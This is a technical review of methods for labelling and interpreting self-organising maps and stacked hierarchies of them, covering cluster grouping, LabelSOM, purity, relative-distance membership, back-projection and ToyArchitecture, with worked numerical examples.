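A third picture, the hit histogram, shows how many inputs each unit wins. In Baum's example, the units in the rift win at most one or two inputs each. Sparse or empty units are normal along a border, since few inputs lie there, but their prototypes need careful interpretation. Once training has settled, an empty unit's prototype depends entirely on inputs that other units win, so it can describe something that isn't in the data.

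### Grouping units into clusters

A concept such as "bird" usually covers several units, so the next step is to group them. *Analyzing, Labeling and Interacting with SOMs for Knowledge Management* (Roiger, 2007) uses agglomerative clustering, which starts with every unit as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters until one is left. The user then chooses which stage's clusters to use. Methods differ in how they measure similarity between clusters. Ward's method merges the pair that adds least to the total squared distance between prototypes and their cluster centres.

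Baum applied Ward's method to the map with the Y-shaped rift and asked for three clusters. The cluster borders followed the rift and separated the three known groups, though not perfectly. This was an easy case because the data contained three groups and Baum already knew that.

The method returns as many clusters as the user asks for, whether or not the data have any borders. Suppose six units in a row have prototypes at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The U-matrix is flat, since every neighbouring distance is 1. If Ward's method first merges the units into three pairs, joining the middle pair to either of the others increases the within-cluster sum of squares by the same amount. A user who asks for two clusters will therefore get a border after the second unit or after the fourth, depending on how the software breaks ties. The printed map shows a sharp line in either case. A reader can check whether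 a cluster has a real border by laying the cluster lines over the U-matrix and seeing whether they follow a ridge.

### Labels from known examples

If some of the inputs already have categories, each unit or cluster can take the name of its most common category. Rauber describes how the Websom project, which mapped articles from Usenet discussion groups, labelled each unit with the newsgroup that most of its articles came from.

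Purity measures how well such labels fit. Count the inputs in each unit that belong to the unit's most common category, add up these counts, and divide by the number of inputs:

Purity = (1/N) Σ (size of the largest category in each unit)

Purity is the average precision of the units' labels, weighted by the number of inputs each unit wins. A unit with 51 dogs and 49 foxes contributes 51 correct inputs out of 100. Purity can be high even when a few units are badly mixed, if many others are clean. It is safer to show the share of the largest category for each unit, or a small chart of all its categories.

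Forest and colleagues warn that purity is easy to raise by adding units. If every input has its own unit, purity is 1 even though the map has grouped nothing. Purity also doesn't register low recall. If thirty units each win only dogs, all thirty are pure, although each covers only a fraction of the dogs. The class scatter index helps by measuring how fragmented each category is on the map. It counts the separate patches of neighbouring units that contain at least one member of the category, then averages the counts over all categories. Dogs spread over three patches, for example, count as 3. The index is sensitive to strays, since a single misplaced dog is enough to make a patch.

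Majority vote can only return categories that somebody has already defined. If a map of newsgroup articles has separated angry articles from calm ones, the labels will still be newsgroup names. Majority vote also tends to hide rare categories. If one input in twenty is of a rare kind and these inputs are spread evenly over the map, they are outvoted in every unit and their category never appears in the labels. Sometimes the inputs' own names tell most readers little. Rauber's abstracts were named with the first three letters of an author's name and a short form of the conference, which helps only readers who know the authors.

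### Labels from consistent attributes

LabelSOM, Rauber's method, needs no categories. It uses the names of the input variables and looks for those on which a unit's inputs agree. For each unit and each variable, it adds up the differences between the prototype's value and the values of the inputs that the unit wins:

q = Σ |w − x|

A small q means that the inputs all have about the same value for that variable as the prototype.

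Suppose a unit wins five animals, and take its prototype to be their average.

| Attribute | Values for the five animals | Mean | Summed deviation | Label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feathers | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Flies | 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.6 | 2.4 | No, inconsistent |
| Hooves | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | No, consistent but absent |

For "flies", three animals differ from the mean by 0.4 and two by 0.6, which gives 2.4. "Hooves" is as consistent as "feathers", but only because none of the animals has any. LabelSOM excludes such attributes by requiring the prototype's value to exceed a threshold, τ. Rauber set τ to 0.2 for the animal map. The threshold is essential for text because most words are missing from most documents, and these missing words would otherwise supply nearly all the labels. In other data, the absence of an attribute may be worth reporting, and Rauber allows for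 that.

Neighbouring units also have some influence on real prototypes. If the prototype in this example were 0.9 for feathers, 0.5 for flies and 0.1 for hooves, the summed deviations would be 0.5, 2.5 and 0.5. "Feathers" and "hooves" would still tie, and the threshold would still separate them.

The number of labels a user requests can change the result. Rauber and Merkl's *Automatic Labeling of Self-Organizing Maps* describes taking a set number of attributes with the smallest deviations, provided they pass the threshold. A user who asks for two labels in the five-animal example gets "feathers" and "flies", although two of the five animals don't fly. It is therefore better to print each deviation next to its label or to cap the deviation.

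On Rauber's animal map, with up to five labels per unit, the method gave the birds "feathers" and "2 legs" and the mammals "4 legs" and "hair". One unit with no animals mapped to it received the labels "small", "2 legs", "big", "4 legs" and "hair", because with no inputs to add up, q is 0 for every attribute, and every attribute above the threshold looks perfectly consistent. Empty units are common on small datasets. Two pairs of animals in the table have identical attributes, which leaves 14 different inputs for 36 units, so at least 22 units must be empty.

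A mixed unit can produce a similar list. If a unit wins two birds and three mammals, its prototype has values near 0.4 for "feathers" and 0.6 for "hair". Both values pass the threshold, so both labels may appear if the user asks for enough of them. The hit histogram distinguishes a mixed unit from an empty one, because only the mixed unit wins inputs. An empty unit needs no label, but a mixed unit's inputs need checking, and the map may need to be larger.

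The summed deviation, like any distance on the map, also depends on how each variable is scaled. For five birds between 0.3 and 0.4 metres long, the deviations from their average length add up to at most 0.24, far less than the 2.4 for "flies". In centimetres, the same deviations could add up to 24. Dividing each deviation by the variable's spread over the whole dataset would remove this effect.

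Rauber's text map had 49 units for 48 abstracts. Neighbouring units shared labels such as "gait", "pattern" and "malfunction", and combining units with shared labels gave eight clusters, each with a list of words to justify it. But the labels for one unit, which held a single abstract, included "aiming", "active" and "employ" as well as "gait". With no other abstracts in the unit to compare, consistency does little to separate the abstract's subject from its incidental vocabulary. Rauber writes that these labels probably cannot be used directly as class names, and suggests that a person choose the best terms from the list.

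### Labels that set a cluster apart

LabelSOM uses only the inputs inside a unit. On a map of mammals, "hair" would be consistent and present in every unit, so it would not distinguish any of them. A method by Lagus and Kaski, which Roiger summarises, also uses data from outside the cluster. It requires a good keyword to be prominent in the cluster relative to both the cluster's other words and the keyword's own use in the whole collection.

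An invented example shows how the three methods can disagree. A cluster holds 10 animals, and the rest of the map holds 100.

| Label | Method that favours it | Applies inside (of 10) | Applies outside (of 100) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | Majority vote | 6 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Hair | LabelSOM | 10 | 90 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Hooves | Comparison with the rest | 8 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.62 |

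"Hair" is true of every animal in the cluster but would hardly help anyone pick out its members. "Cow" is the most specific label but is wrong for four animals in ten. "Hooves" is the best compromise. A person who saw all three rows might write "hoofed animals, mostly cows", which none of the methods would produce alone.

Lagus and Kaski require a keyword both to be prominent inside the cluster and to distinguish it from the rest of the map, and both conditions are needed. If one of the ten animals in the cluster wears a bell and no other animal on the map does, "bell" distinguishes the cluster perfectly but describes only a tenth of it, so the first condition excludes it.

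The comparison makes the label depend on the rest of the collection. If someone adds 200 horses elsewhere on the map, "hooves" no longer sets this cluster apart, even though none of its members has changed. Lagus and Kaski also exclude the area immediately around a cluster from the comparison, since neighbouring units usually hold similar inputs and a word can be a good keyword even if they share it. This gives sensible names for regions, but the label may not distinguish a cluster from the clusters next to it, where most of the borderline inputs lie.

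### Membership by degree

With these labels, an input either falls in the labelled class or does not. Gliozzi and Plunkett, in *Grounding Bayesian accounts of numerosity and variability effects in a similarity-based framework*, use a map to model how people extend a category to new things, and their measure gives a degree of membership. It starts from known examples of a category C. The map's representation of C is the set of units that win those examples. For a new item y, the relative distance is

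rd(y, C) = (distance from y to the nearest prototype in C's set) / (largest distance from any known example of C to its own winning prototype)

and the degree of membership is e^(−rd). Gliozzi and Plunkett say that the denominator expresses the "precision" of the category. This is a different idea from the precision of a label, and it runs in reverse, since a large distance means low precision. "Spread" is a less confusing word for the denominator.

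Suppose a new animal lies at a distance of 1 from the nearest dog prototype. If the known dogs lie up to 0.5 from their own prototypes, the relative distance is 2 and the degree of membership is about 0.14. If they lie up to 2 away, the relative distance is 0.5 and the degree of membership is about 0.61. The same distance therefore lowers membership less when the known members of a category are more spread out around their prototypes.

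This matches findings that people extend a category beyond the range of its known examples less readily when they have seen more examples within that range, and more readily when the examples are more varied. Gliozzi and Plunkett first trained maps of nine units on points along a line, showing each point once. With examples at 50 and 60, the mean degree of membership for the rightmost test point was 0.05. It fell to 0.03 with six examples between 50 and 60, and rose to 0.28 with examples at 30 and 60. These runs used an unusually high learning rate and almost no neighbourhood effect. In a later simulation with 25 units, ten further categories and standard training, more examples lowered the degree from 0.33 to 0.13, and greater variety raised it from 0.08 to 0.26.

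This measure shows which inputs are doubtful members of a category. It needs stored examples, and because the spread is a maximum, one odd example can change the result a great deal. If nine dogs lie within 0.5 of their prototypes and a tenth lies at 2, the tenth raises the new animal's degree of membership from 0.14 to 0.61. If a cat is mislabelled as a dog, its winning unit is added to the dog category, and every cat near that unit is then rated as a likely dog. Gliozzi and Plunkett also say it is unclear how well their approach would work with few examples when several categories have a complicated structure.

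### From distances to logical statements

*On a plausible concept-wise multipreference semantics and its relations with self-organising maps* (Giordano, Gliozzi and Theseider Dupré, 2020) uses relative distance to check statements such as "typical penguins are birds" against a trained map. Each category with known examples becomes a concept name. An input is a member of a category if its relative distance is no greater than that of the category's worst-fitting known example. This limit is always 1, unless every example coincides with its prototype, because an example's winning unit is the closest on the whole map and belongs to the category's set. The most typical members are at distance 0 and include the prototypes in the set.

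To test "typical penguins are birds", one measures the relative distance from "bird" of every unit that is the winning unit for a known penguin. The statement holds if none of these distances exceeds 1. Suppose the known birds include no penguins, the spread of "bird" is 0.8, and the penguin prototypes lie up to 0.6 from the nearest bird prototype. The largest relative distance is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so the statement holds. A smaller value would make the statement more plausible. The test uses only the winning units of known examples because checking every possible input would be impractical.

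The test for "all penguins are birds" is stricter. The largest relative distance of the penguin units from "bird", plus the limit for penguins, must not exceed the limit for birds. Both limits are 1, so the statement passes only if every penguin prototype coincides with a bird prototype. It fails for the penguins above because 0.75 + 1 is more than 1. A false statement can also pass, because the test adds distances measured on different scales. Suppose one unit wins all the known penguins and all the known birds, with the penguins up to 2 away from its prototype and the birds up to 1 away. The sum is 0 + 1, so the statement passes, but the penguin at distance 2 has a relative distance of 2 from "bird" and is therefore not a member of that class.

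Giordano, Gliozzi and Theseider Dupré (2021), in *A conditional, a fuzzy and a probabilistic interpretation of self-organising maps*, add a version in which statements are true to a degree. Each input belongs to a concept to degree e^(−rd). In one of the fuzzy logics they discuss, the degree of a combined concept is the smaller of the two degrees, so something that is an elephant to degree 0.9 and white to degree 0.6 is a white elephant to degree 0.6. For "all penguins are birds", each input gets a value, which is either its bird degree or one minus its penguin degree, whichever is larger. The statement is true to the lowest of these values over all inputs. An input that is a penguin to degree 0.9 and a bird to degree 0.3 has the value 0.3, so the statement is then true to degree 0.3 at most.

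These methods let a person check whether a map's categories relate to each other as their names suggest. If "typical penguins are birds" does not hold, something is wrong with the labels, the examples or the map. But the concept names still come from the labelled examples, so the logic cannot be used to name a class that has none.

### Classes that change from map to map

All these labels describe one trained map, and another map of the same data may have different classes. Guérin and colleagues note that the user fixes the number and layout of the units in advance. A map of the animals with two units would probably separate birds from mammals, while a map with 36 can give most animals a unit of their own. QE and purity can't be used to choose the right size, because both tend to improve as the map grows.

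Databionic ESOM, a software project for very large maps, goes further and regards the small maps in most published work as a misuse of the method. It argues that a map with a few tens of units is almost identical to k-means clustering with one cluster per unit, and it recommends at least a few thousand units. Many units on such a large map may be empty, so labels should be given to regions bounded by ridges in the U-matrix instead of to single units. A label for "unit 14" on a small map may therefore have no counterpart on a large one, even if both maps represent the data well.

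Random starts and training settings also move classes around the grid, so comparing maps by position is useless. One remedy Baum describes is to train a stack of maps together so that each input stays in the same region on all of them, but this doesn't work for maps already trained separately.

A simpler check ignores positions and compares which inputs share a class. Suppose one map groups four animals as {dog, wolf} and {cat, lion}, and another groups them as {dog, wolf, cat} and {lion}. The maps agree on three of the six possible pairs, since both put the dog and wolf together and both separate the lion from each of them. That is no more agreement than expected by chance, so the adjusted Rand index, which corrects for chance, is 0. For labelling, checking one class at a time is more useful. If dog and wolf share a class on nearly every map while cat and lion do so on only half of them,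 a label for the first class is much safer than a label for the second.

Ubukata and colleagues start all their maps from the principal components of the data, which removes the variation due to random starts. Retraining a map this way, with the same data and a fixed procedure, gives the same classes every time, but this shows only that the procedure is repeatable. To find out whether a class depends on accidents of the sample, one has to leave out some inputs at random, retrain, and see whether the class reappears.

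## Reading the upper layers of stacked maps

The methods for labelling a single map assume that a person can read its prototypes, or at least the inputs behind them. This may not hold in a hierarchy of maps, where some prototypes may consist of grid positions on other maps. Whether it does depends on what passes between the maps, and researchers use "hierarchical" for two very different arrangements. In a dividing hierarchy, each new map uses the original inputs to sort the members of one existing class more finely. In a compositional stack, an upper map receives only the winning grid positions from the maps below it.

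### Hierarchies that divide a class

In *The Growing Hierarchical Self-Organizing Map*, Dittenbach, Merkl and Rauber describe a dividing hierarchy in which the data determine the size of each map and the number of levels. The program starts with a single unit whose prototype is the average of all the inputs. A unit's error is the sum of the distances from its inputs to its prototype. The program then trains a map, initially of 2 by 2 units, on all the inputs. After a fixed number of steps, it finds the unit with the largest error and inserts a row or column of new units between that unit and its most dissimilar neighbour. It repeats this process until the average error of the map's units falls to a chosen fraction of the first unit's error. If the first unit's error is 1,000 and the fraction is 0.1, the map grows until the average is 100.

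A second threshold determines which units get a map of their own. If it is 0.03, every unit with an error above 30 (0.03 × 1,000) gets one. A unit with an error of 120 passes its inputs, unchanged, to a new 2 by 2 map, which grows until its units' average error falls to 12. The process ends when no unit's error exceeds 30, and some branches may be much deeper than others.

No map in this hierarchy takes another's outputs as its inputs, so none is an upper layer in the strict sense. Every prototype is a list of the original measurements, so component planes, LabelSOM and the other single-map methods work at every level. A unit's full label is the chain of labels leading to it, so a unit on a map that divides the birds only needs a label that separates it from the other units on that map, such as "swims".

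A unit may have its own map because it receives many inputs, even if those inputs are similar. The error is a sum, so 100 inputs that each lie 0.5 from the prototype give an error of 50, which is enough for a new map in this example. Four inputs that each lie 5 away give an error of only 20. Later maps cannot correct mistakes made at an earlier level. If the first map puts the penguin with the fish, no later map can return it to the birds.

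Dittenbach and colleagues tested the method on the 1990 edition of the CIA World Factbook, using 245 documents and the weights of 959 keywords. The first map had 5 by 5 units, with mostly Latin American countries in the upper left and African countries in the lower left. On one of the further maps, one unit held Argentina, Chile and Uruguay, and another held El Salvador, Nicaragua and Honduras. Dittenbach and colleagues attribute this geographic grouping, which the method was not meant to produce, to the similar climates, economies and political systems of neighbouring countries. The keyword weights might show that the countries in the first of these units are grouped by trade or climate, even though "Southern South America" is a natural label for them.

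*parHSOM* (2026) argues that dividing hierarchies are explainable and trustworthy because they keep the simplicity and ordered layout of a single map. This is a good argument that each prototype is readable, but there are many more prototypes to read. If each of 25 units has its own map of 25 units, someone has to label another 625. The argument also doesn't extend to compositional stacks, even though *Clustering Properties of Hierarchical Self-Organizing Maps* (Lampinen and Oja, 1992) calls a stack of that kind by the same name, hierarchical self-organizing map.

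### Classes made of separate regions

Lampinen and Oja's stack is about as simple as a compositional stack can be. The first map finds the winning unit for an input and passes only that unit's index (its position on the grid) to the second map, which finds its own winning unit for the index.

On a single map, the inputs closest to a unit's prototype fill a convex region, so a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. The average of the unit's inputs therefore lies in that region too. A unit on the second map wins for several units of the first, so its class is a union of several convex regions. This union can have any shape, including a ring, a spiral or several separate pieces, and the average of its inputs may lie outside it.

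For example, a class might consist of five points on a half circle: (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71), (0, 1), (−0.71, 0.71) and (−1, 0). Each point is 1 unit from the circle's centre, but their average, (0, 0.48), lies inside the curve, where there are no inputs. Lampinen and Oja show a stack that divides spiral-shaped data into two classes, with 100 units in the first map and two in the second. In a spiral, another arm can pass through the space inside the curve, so the average of one class may even belong to the other.

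Lampinen and Oja point out that a stack can represent a class of any shape, but nothing guarantees that it will learn a particular one. They consider it meaningless to ask for such a guarantee in unsupervised learning, because there is no target. But the guarantee matters to someone who wants to name the classes, because that person's own concepts are then the target.

They also compared stacks with single maps on artificial data from ten elongated classes. Labelling each unit with its most common class mislabelled 26.3% of the inputs in the stack and 30.7% on the single map. A classifier that used all the data would have had an error of about 5%, so both methods lost a lot of information. The stack's units mixed fewer classes, but the single map needed fewer units to cover each class. Labels on the stack's units therefore tended to have higher precision but lower recall.

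### Three compositional designs

A stack for images usually has several winners to pass upward, one for each part of the image. The designs of Miller and Lommel, Liu and colleagues, and Friedlander combine these winners in different ways.

Miller and Lommel's hierarchical quilted map arranges recurrent self-organising maps in a pyramid. A recurrent map chooses its winner using recent inputs as well as the current one. In the usual version, each unit keeps a running value y, which changes with every input x:

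y ← (1 − β)·y + β·(x − w)

Here w is the unit's prototype and β sets how fast older inputs fade. The unit whose y is closest to zero wins. Suppose β is 0.5, both running values start at zero, and the inputs alternate between 0 and 1. A unit with the prototype 0.5 then has y values of −0.25, 0.13, −0.19 and 0.16, while a unit with the prototype 1 has −0.5, −0.25, −0.63 and −0.31. The first unit wins every time, even when the input is 1. Its class is an alternation between dark and light, although its prototype of 0.5 looks like a steady grey.

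This memory lets a map group different pictures of the same thing. A square sliding across the field produces different pixel patterns in quick succession, and a unit that wins throughout comes to represent the square in any of those positions. Miller and Lommel reported that their stack learned to classify several shapes regardless of position and size, though the test was very small, with a field of 7 by 7 pixels. Most of the tests in *python hqsom*, an independent reimplementation, are based on replicating the original results, but the project publishes no results of its own.

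Lessmann and Würtz (2014), in *Learning invariant object recognition from temporal correlation in a hierarchical network*, also train a network to group views that follow each other in time. If crosses regularly followed squares in training, one unit may respond to both, and a reader who knows only what the pictures look like will not see why.

*Deep Self-Organizing Map for visual classification* (Liu, Wang and Gong, 2015) describes a network that stacks layers of maps without using memory. The first layer contains several maps, each covering one region of the image. A sampling layer arranges the indices of their winning units in a new 2D grid, and a second layer of maps takes regions of this grid as input. Each map in the second layer therefore combines information from a larger part of the image than a first-layer map does. Liu and colleagues report that this design outperformed a single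 map trained with class labels by about 7% on both MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and CASIA-HWDB1.1, a set of handwritten Chinese characters.

The numbering of the units matters if an upper map averages their indices. If a designer numbers a 10 by 10 map row by row from 1 to 100, units 10 and 11 lie at opposite edges of the grid, while units 5 and 15 are neighbours. An upper map that uses these numbers treats 10 and 11 as nearly the same and 5 and 15 as far apart. Giving the upper map each unit's row and column separately avoids this.

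Friedlander (2018), in *Pattern Analysis with Layered Self-Organizing Maps*, does pass on rows and columns. Each layer has two steps, scan and match. The scan step moves a square window across the image and lists the values inside it. If the image has s pixels per side, the window p, and each move is v pixels, there are

u = (s − p)/v + 1

windows per side. A digit of 28 by 28 pixels and a window of 7 by 7 that moves one pixel at a time give 22 windows per side, or 484 in all. The match step replaces the 49 brightness values in each window with the row and column of its winning unit. All the windows share one map, so a reader has to learn only one set of patches.

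A second scan can repeat this on the grid of winners. In a two-layer stack, a single window covers the whole grid, and the top map receives 968 numbers for each digit. During training, it also receives ten class values, 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others. Friedlander labels each top unit with the digit whose class value is largest in the unit's prototype.

Friedlander tested many versions on MNIST. The table compares those that used 1,000 images, 50,000 training steps and maps of 50 by 50 units.

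| Layers | Versions tested | Accuracy on validation images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.868 |
| 2 | 13 | 0.614 to 0.913 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.831 to 0.877 |

Six of the thirteen two-layer versions beat the single map here, although choosing the best of thirteen biases the comparison in favor of the two-layer design. A single map of 100 by 100 units, trained on 20,000 images, had the highest accuracy overall, at 0.937. Friedlander concludes that adding layers did not improve performance. These figures measure how well the top labels predict the digit, but not whether a person can tell what the layers in between represent.

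In later work, Ferles, Papanikolaou and colleagues put a map on top of a deep image network, so only the top layer has the ordered grid (*Deep Self-Organizing Map of Convolutional Layers for Clustering and Visualizing Image Data*, 2021).

### Labels that shape the map

The training input for Friedlander's stack included the class values, so the program did not find the class of a top unit labelled "4" entirely by itself. The influence of the class values depends on their scale. A wrong digit in a prototype adds 2 to the squared distance, as much as a winner that is one row and one column off in one of the 484 windows. Unless someone scales the class values up, the winners' positions will largely decide the grouping.

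Labels have much more influence on the stacked maps in *Classifier with Hierarchical Topographical Maps as Internal Representation* (Trappenberg, Hollensen and Hartono, 2014). The classification error controls how each prototype moves, and can pull it towards an input, as in ordinary training, or push it away.

Separate maps were trained on Ritter and Kohonen's sixteen animals, with labels for diet, speed, and whether the animal was a bird. The duck and the zebra, both labeled herbivores, were far apart on the ordinary map but close together on the map trained with diet labels.

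In another test, using measurements of iris flowers, the first layer separated one class from the other two, and the second layer separated all three. Across four datasets, the gaps between classes grew from the first layer to the second. This made the upper map easier to read, but only in terms of the labels that Trappenberg and colleagues had supplied, so a region of carnivores on such a map does not show that the data divide naturally by diet.

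### Back-projection and stored inputs

A person can interpret an unlabeled upper unit by starting from its prototype or from the inputs that activate it. Doing both is best, because each can reveal mistakes in an interpretation based on the other.

Back-projection translates an upper unit's prototype down through the layers into the form of an input. In the two-map stack described earlier, the first map passes on the positions of its winning units for the left and right halves of a photograph. One upper unit had the prototype (2.4, 7.1, 8.8, 3.0), which rounds to row 2, column 7 for the left half and row 9, column 3 for the right half. The person interpreting the unit looks up the first map's prototypes at these two positions and places the two pictures side by side.

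Overlapping windows require another step. With 7 by 7 windows that move one pixel at a time, a pixel near the middle of the image lies in 49 windows, and the patches found for them may give it 49 different values. Friedlander's program averages these values. In stacks of three or more layers, it also has to average and round grid positions on the way down, because it can look up only whole positions. Friedlander's tests suggest that avoiding overlap would greatly reduce accuracy. The two-layer stack with 7 by 7 windows had an accuracy of 0.913 when the windows moved one pixel at a time and 0.614 when they didn't overlap.

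Friedlander also drew the upper prototypes directly, using red for the row and blue for the column, and small images of digits appeared. Friedlander says the reason is not known. Windows containing similar strokes may have winners close together on the lower map and so get similar colours. The images show that grid positions can preserve the overall shape of an input.

The other source of evidence is the set of inputs that activate the unit. The person runs the stack on a large collection of inputs, keeps those for which this unit wins, and looks at a random sample and the clearest cases. Comparing these inputs with the back-projection helps the person decide what to do next.

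| Back-projection | Inputs that activate the unit | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Resemble it | Choose a label and test its boundary |
| Clear | Do not resemble it | Discard the picture and check the winners in each patch |
| Blurred | Have something obvious in common | Label from the inputs, and find out what varies |
| Blurred | Seem unrelated | Look for subgroups, sequences or relations before choosing a label |

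A clear back-projection that doesn't resemble the inputs can easily mislead, because the mismatch isn't visible in the picture alone. A person can detect this by counting, for each patch, how many of the unit's inputs had a winner at or next to the grid position that the back-projection used. If hardly any did, that part of the picture is an artefact of averaging.

If the collection has known categories, the person can also measure how consistent a top unit is. Friedlander defines consistency as the share of the unit's training images that belong to its most common class, which is the precision of labelling the unit with that class. He suggests changing the prototypes of inconsistent units so that no input matches them and the next-closest unit wins. This may make the remaining labels cleaner, but it changes the model, and the inputs that move to new units may fit them badly.

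### When the average is a unit that never won

The most misleading back-projections come from averaging winners that are far apart on the lower map. For example, a 3 by 3 lower map that has learned short strokes might represent a vertical stroke at (0, 0), a diagonal stroke at (1, 1), and a horizontal stroke at (2, 2). Suppose an upper unit wins two images that differ in only one patch, which contains a vertical stroke in one image and a horizontal stroke in the other. If the two winners' positions are averaged equally, the result is (1, 1), and the back-projection shows a diagonal stroke that neither image has in that patch.

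The winners in that patch are at (0, 0) and (2, 2), which average to (1, 1). Back-projection therefore shows a clear diagonal stroke, although neither image contains one and the unit at (1, 1) did not win for either. Rounding can't reveal the error, because both coordinates are already whole numbers. The upper map is unlikely to separate the two images, because they match in every other patch and this one adds only 2 to each image's squared distance from the average.

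Averaging positions works well when the winners are close together, for example in rows 2 and 3, but not when some are in row 0 and others in row 6. The prototype alone does not distinguish these cases.

Giving each lower unit a separate value solves this problem. Nine values then describe the patch, with 1 for the winner and 0 for the other units. The average of the two images has 0.5 for the unit at (0, 0), 0.5 for the unit at (2, 2) and 0 elsewhere, which correctly means "either vertical or horizontal". If three images in four had vertical strokes, the values would be 0.75 and 0.25.

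With a lower map of 50 by 50 units and 484 windows, this code increases the upper input from 968 values to 1.21 million. It also discards the order of the lower map, because any two different winners are equally far apart. A vertical stroke is then as far from a slightly tilted stroke as from a horizontal one, so the upper map may split a class that a person would keep together.

A compromise is to give the winner's neighbours smaller values. On a row of five units, with 1 for the winner and 0.5 for its neighbours, a winner at the left end gives (1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0) and one at the right end gives (0, 0, 0, 0.5, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.25, 0, 0.25, 0.5), which still shows two alternatives with nothing between them. Winners that are close together on the row also have similar codes. The squared distance between the codes for the first and second units is 0.75, compared with 2.5 for the first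 and fifth. If the winner had 1 and every other unit had 0, both distances would be 2.

In *Embodied internal models for exploration and control via hierarchical self-organizing maps*, Trinidad Barnech (2026) likewise uses the whole map's response for inference instead of only the winning unit's. A reader then has more values to inspect but can see when several lower units fit an input almost equally well.

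### Classes with no typical picture

Even with better codes, a class's average becomes less useful the less the class depends on position or size, and learning classes that don't depend on them is one of the main reasons for building a stack. For example, a filled square of 3 by 3 pixels fits into a 7 by 7 field in 25 positions. The average of a class containing all 25 pictures is a pale blur, with a brightness of 0.36 in the middle and 0.04 in the corners. A plus sign in the same 25 positions also averages to a pale blur that fades towards the edges, so the averages would hardly help anyone see that one class contains squares and the other plus signs.

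Someone who suspects that a unit ignores position can move the shapes to the same place before averaging them, which would produce a sharp square. Without a guess about what the unit ignores, it is safer to group its inputs by which lower-level units win and show a typical member of each group. For the square, this may produce many similar pictures with the square in different positions, but a person can easily see what stays the same.

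Classes that extend over time need a different kind of display. The bottom layer of the robot controller in *Learning Robot Control using a Hierarchical SOM-based Encoding* represents moments of sensing and movement, and the layers above represent how these moments follow each other. In such a system, an arm at shoulder height could belong to "lifting" or "lowering". A single picture can't show which, so the reader needs to see the sequence of inputs that led up to the unit's response.

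Relations between parts are harder still to read from an average. For example, suppose each image has two halves, and each half contains either a vertical stroke (V) or a horizontal one (H). The class "both halves the same" contains VV and HH, while the class "the halves differ" contains VH and HV. If each type of stroke is coded as 1 when present and 0 when absent, both classes average 0.5 for V and 0.5 for H in each half. Their prototypes would be identical, so two units of an ordinary map could not separate them.

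A stack can represent the relation "both halves match" with one map that has a unit for each combination and a second map that groups the units for VV and HH. The top prototype is then "VV or HH", and a person can work out that the halves match. With 100 kinds of stroke, the same class would be a list of 100 pairs, and the reader would have to notice what they had in common. A random sample of the stored images might help the reader do this, but an average of them would not.

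### An upper map that is easy to name

An upper map can also have clearer categories than the maps below it, as in Newman and Polk's model of 96 objects. Its upper map receives only the grid positions of the winning units on the colour, size, shape and surface maps, or eight numbers per object. On the upper map, unlike the size map, each kind of object occupied one region, although dogs overlapped with cats and trees with bushes. Furniture, vehicles, plants and animals formed larger regions, and living things were separate from nonliving things.

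Newman and Polk repeated the training with many random starts, and the groups appeared every time, though in different places. They also applied a standard clustering method directly to the original ten values. Bicycles were the only kind of object it separated, and its two largest groups combined plants with bicycles and animals with cars, tables and chairs. So the arrangement in the upper map was not simply obvious from the data. A possible reason for the difference is that each property contributes one grid position to the upper map, and so counts equally, whether it began with two values or three.

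The upper prototypes are no easier to read than the lower ones, because a person still has to look up all four positions to see what a unit's objects have in common. But the regions are easy to name because Newman and Polk knew what every object was and the categories happened to form compact groups. The regions on a similar map of unfamiliar objects would be just as clear, but a person would have no names for them.

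### ToyArchitecture's claim to be observable

*ToyArchitecture* (Vítků, Dluhoš and colleagues, 2019) claims that a person can observe learning at each level of its hierarchy, which is made of parts called Experts. Each Expert uses k-means to assign the current input to a cluster and marks that cluster with a 0-or-1 code. It then learns which clusters tend to follow each other. Its output combines the past, current and predicted clusters, and is the input to the Expert above.

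In one experiment, a single Expert learned a short video. Around step 1,700, its pixel predictions improved while its predictions of the next cluster got worse. The clusters were still changing, which improved the pictures but disrupted the sequences the Expert had learned. Inspecting the levels separately was useful because the pixel error alone would not have revealed this. Each of the 60 final clusters covered about seven frames, and a person could view each one as a picture.

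That Expert has no levels above it, however. The same is true of the single Expert in a race-track experiment and the two side-by-side Experts that learned the paddle and the ball in a video-game experiment. Vítků and colleagues report five experiments, and only two of them test the claim about upper levels.

One of these used a recording of the spoken numbers from 1 to 9 and three levels with 80, 50 and 30 clusters. A single Expert got stuck repeating two words, while the full hierarchy replayed the recording correctly. Vítků and colleagues plot the errors, cluster use and cluster transitions at every level. The plots show each level learning, and show that the upper levels learned something useful, but they don't show what each cluster stands for. Vítků and colleagues note that the bottom level probably had a cluster for silence and that the upper levels did not, but they don't identify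 any upper cluster as, say, the word "seven" or the end of a word.

The upper layer comes closer to being interpretable in the other experiment, in which an agent had to find a reward on a small grid. The agent used 44 clusters at the lower level and five at the upper level. Vítków and colleagues back-projected each upper cluster into a picture that shows the agent in several places at once. They describe these pictures as superpositions of several lower-level states. Together, the pictures form a continuous path from anywhere on the grid to the tile beside the reward. Someone who knows the task can label them as stages on the way to the reward.

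Because the codes are 0-or-1, these pictures don't show a false position between the real ones, but they are still ambiguous. An Expert's output includes past and predicted winners, so two agents in one picture may mean that the agent is in either place or that it moves from one to the other. The reader needs to know that there is only one agent and has to look at actual runs to find the order.

Vítků and colleagues call this a particularly good example and say that the clustering was poor in at least one run. They did not measure how often an upper label would be correct, so the experiments are stronger evidence that a person can observe learning than that a person can name what each level has learned. Labels may also become wrong while the system runs, because it keeps learning and its cluster centres can drift. If a lower cluster moves to another part of the grid, every upper prototype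 that refers to it changes meaning, even if the prototype's numbers stay the same.

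## Naming features in deep networks, layer by layer

In a stack of maps, a person can look up an upper prototype's grid positions on the map below. A deep network has no such grid, and an upper unit has only weights on other units, most of which are also unnamed. People therefore seldom start from the weights when naming what the network has learned. They record the activity of a unit or a layer on many inputs and look for something that varies with that activity.

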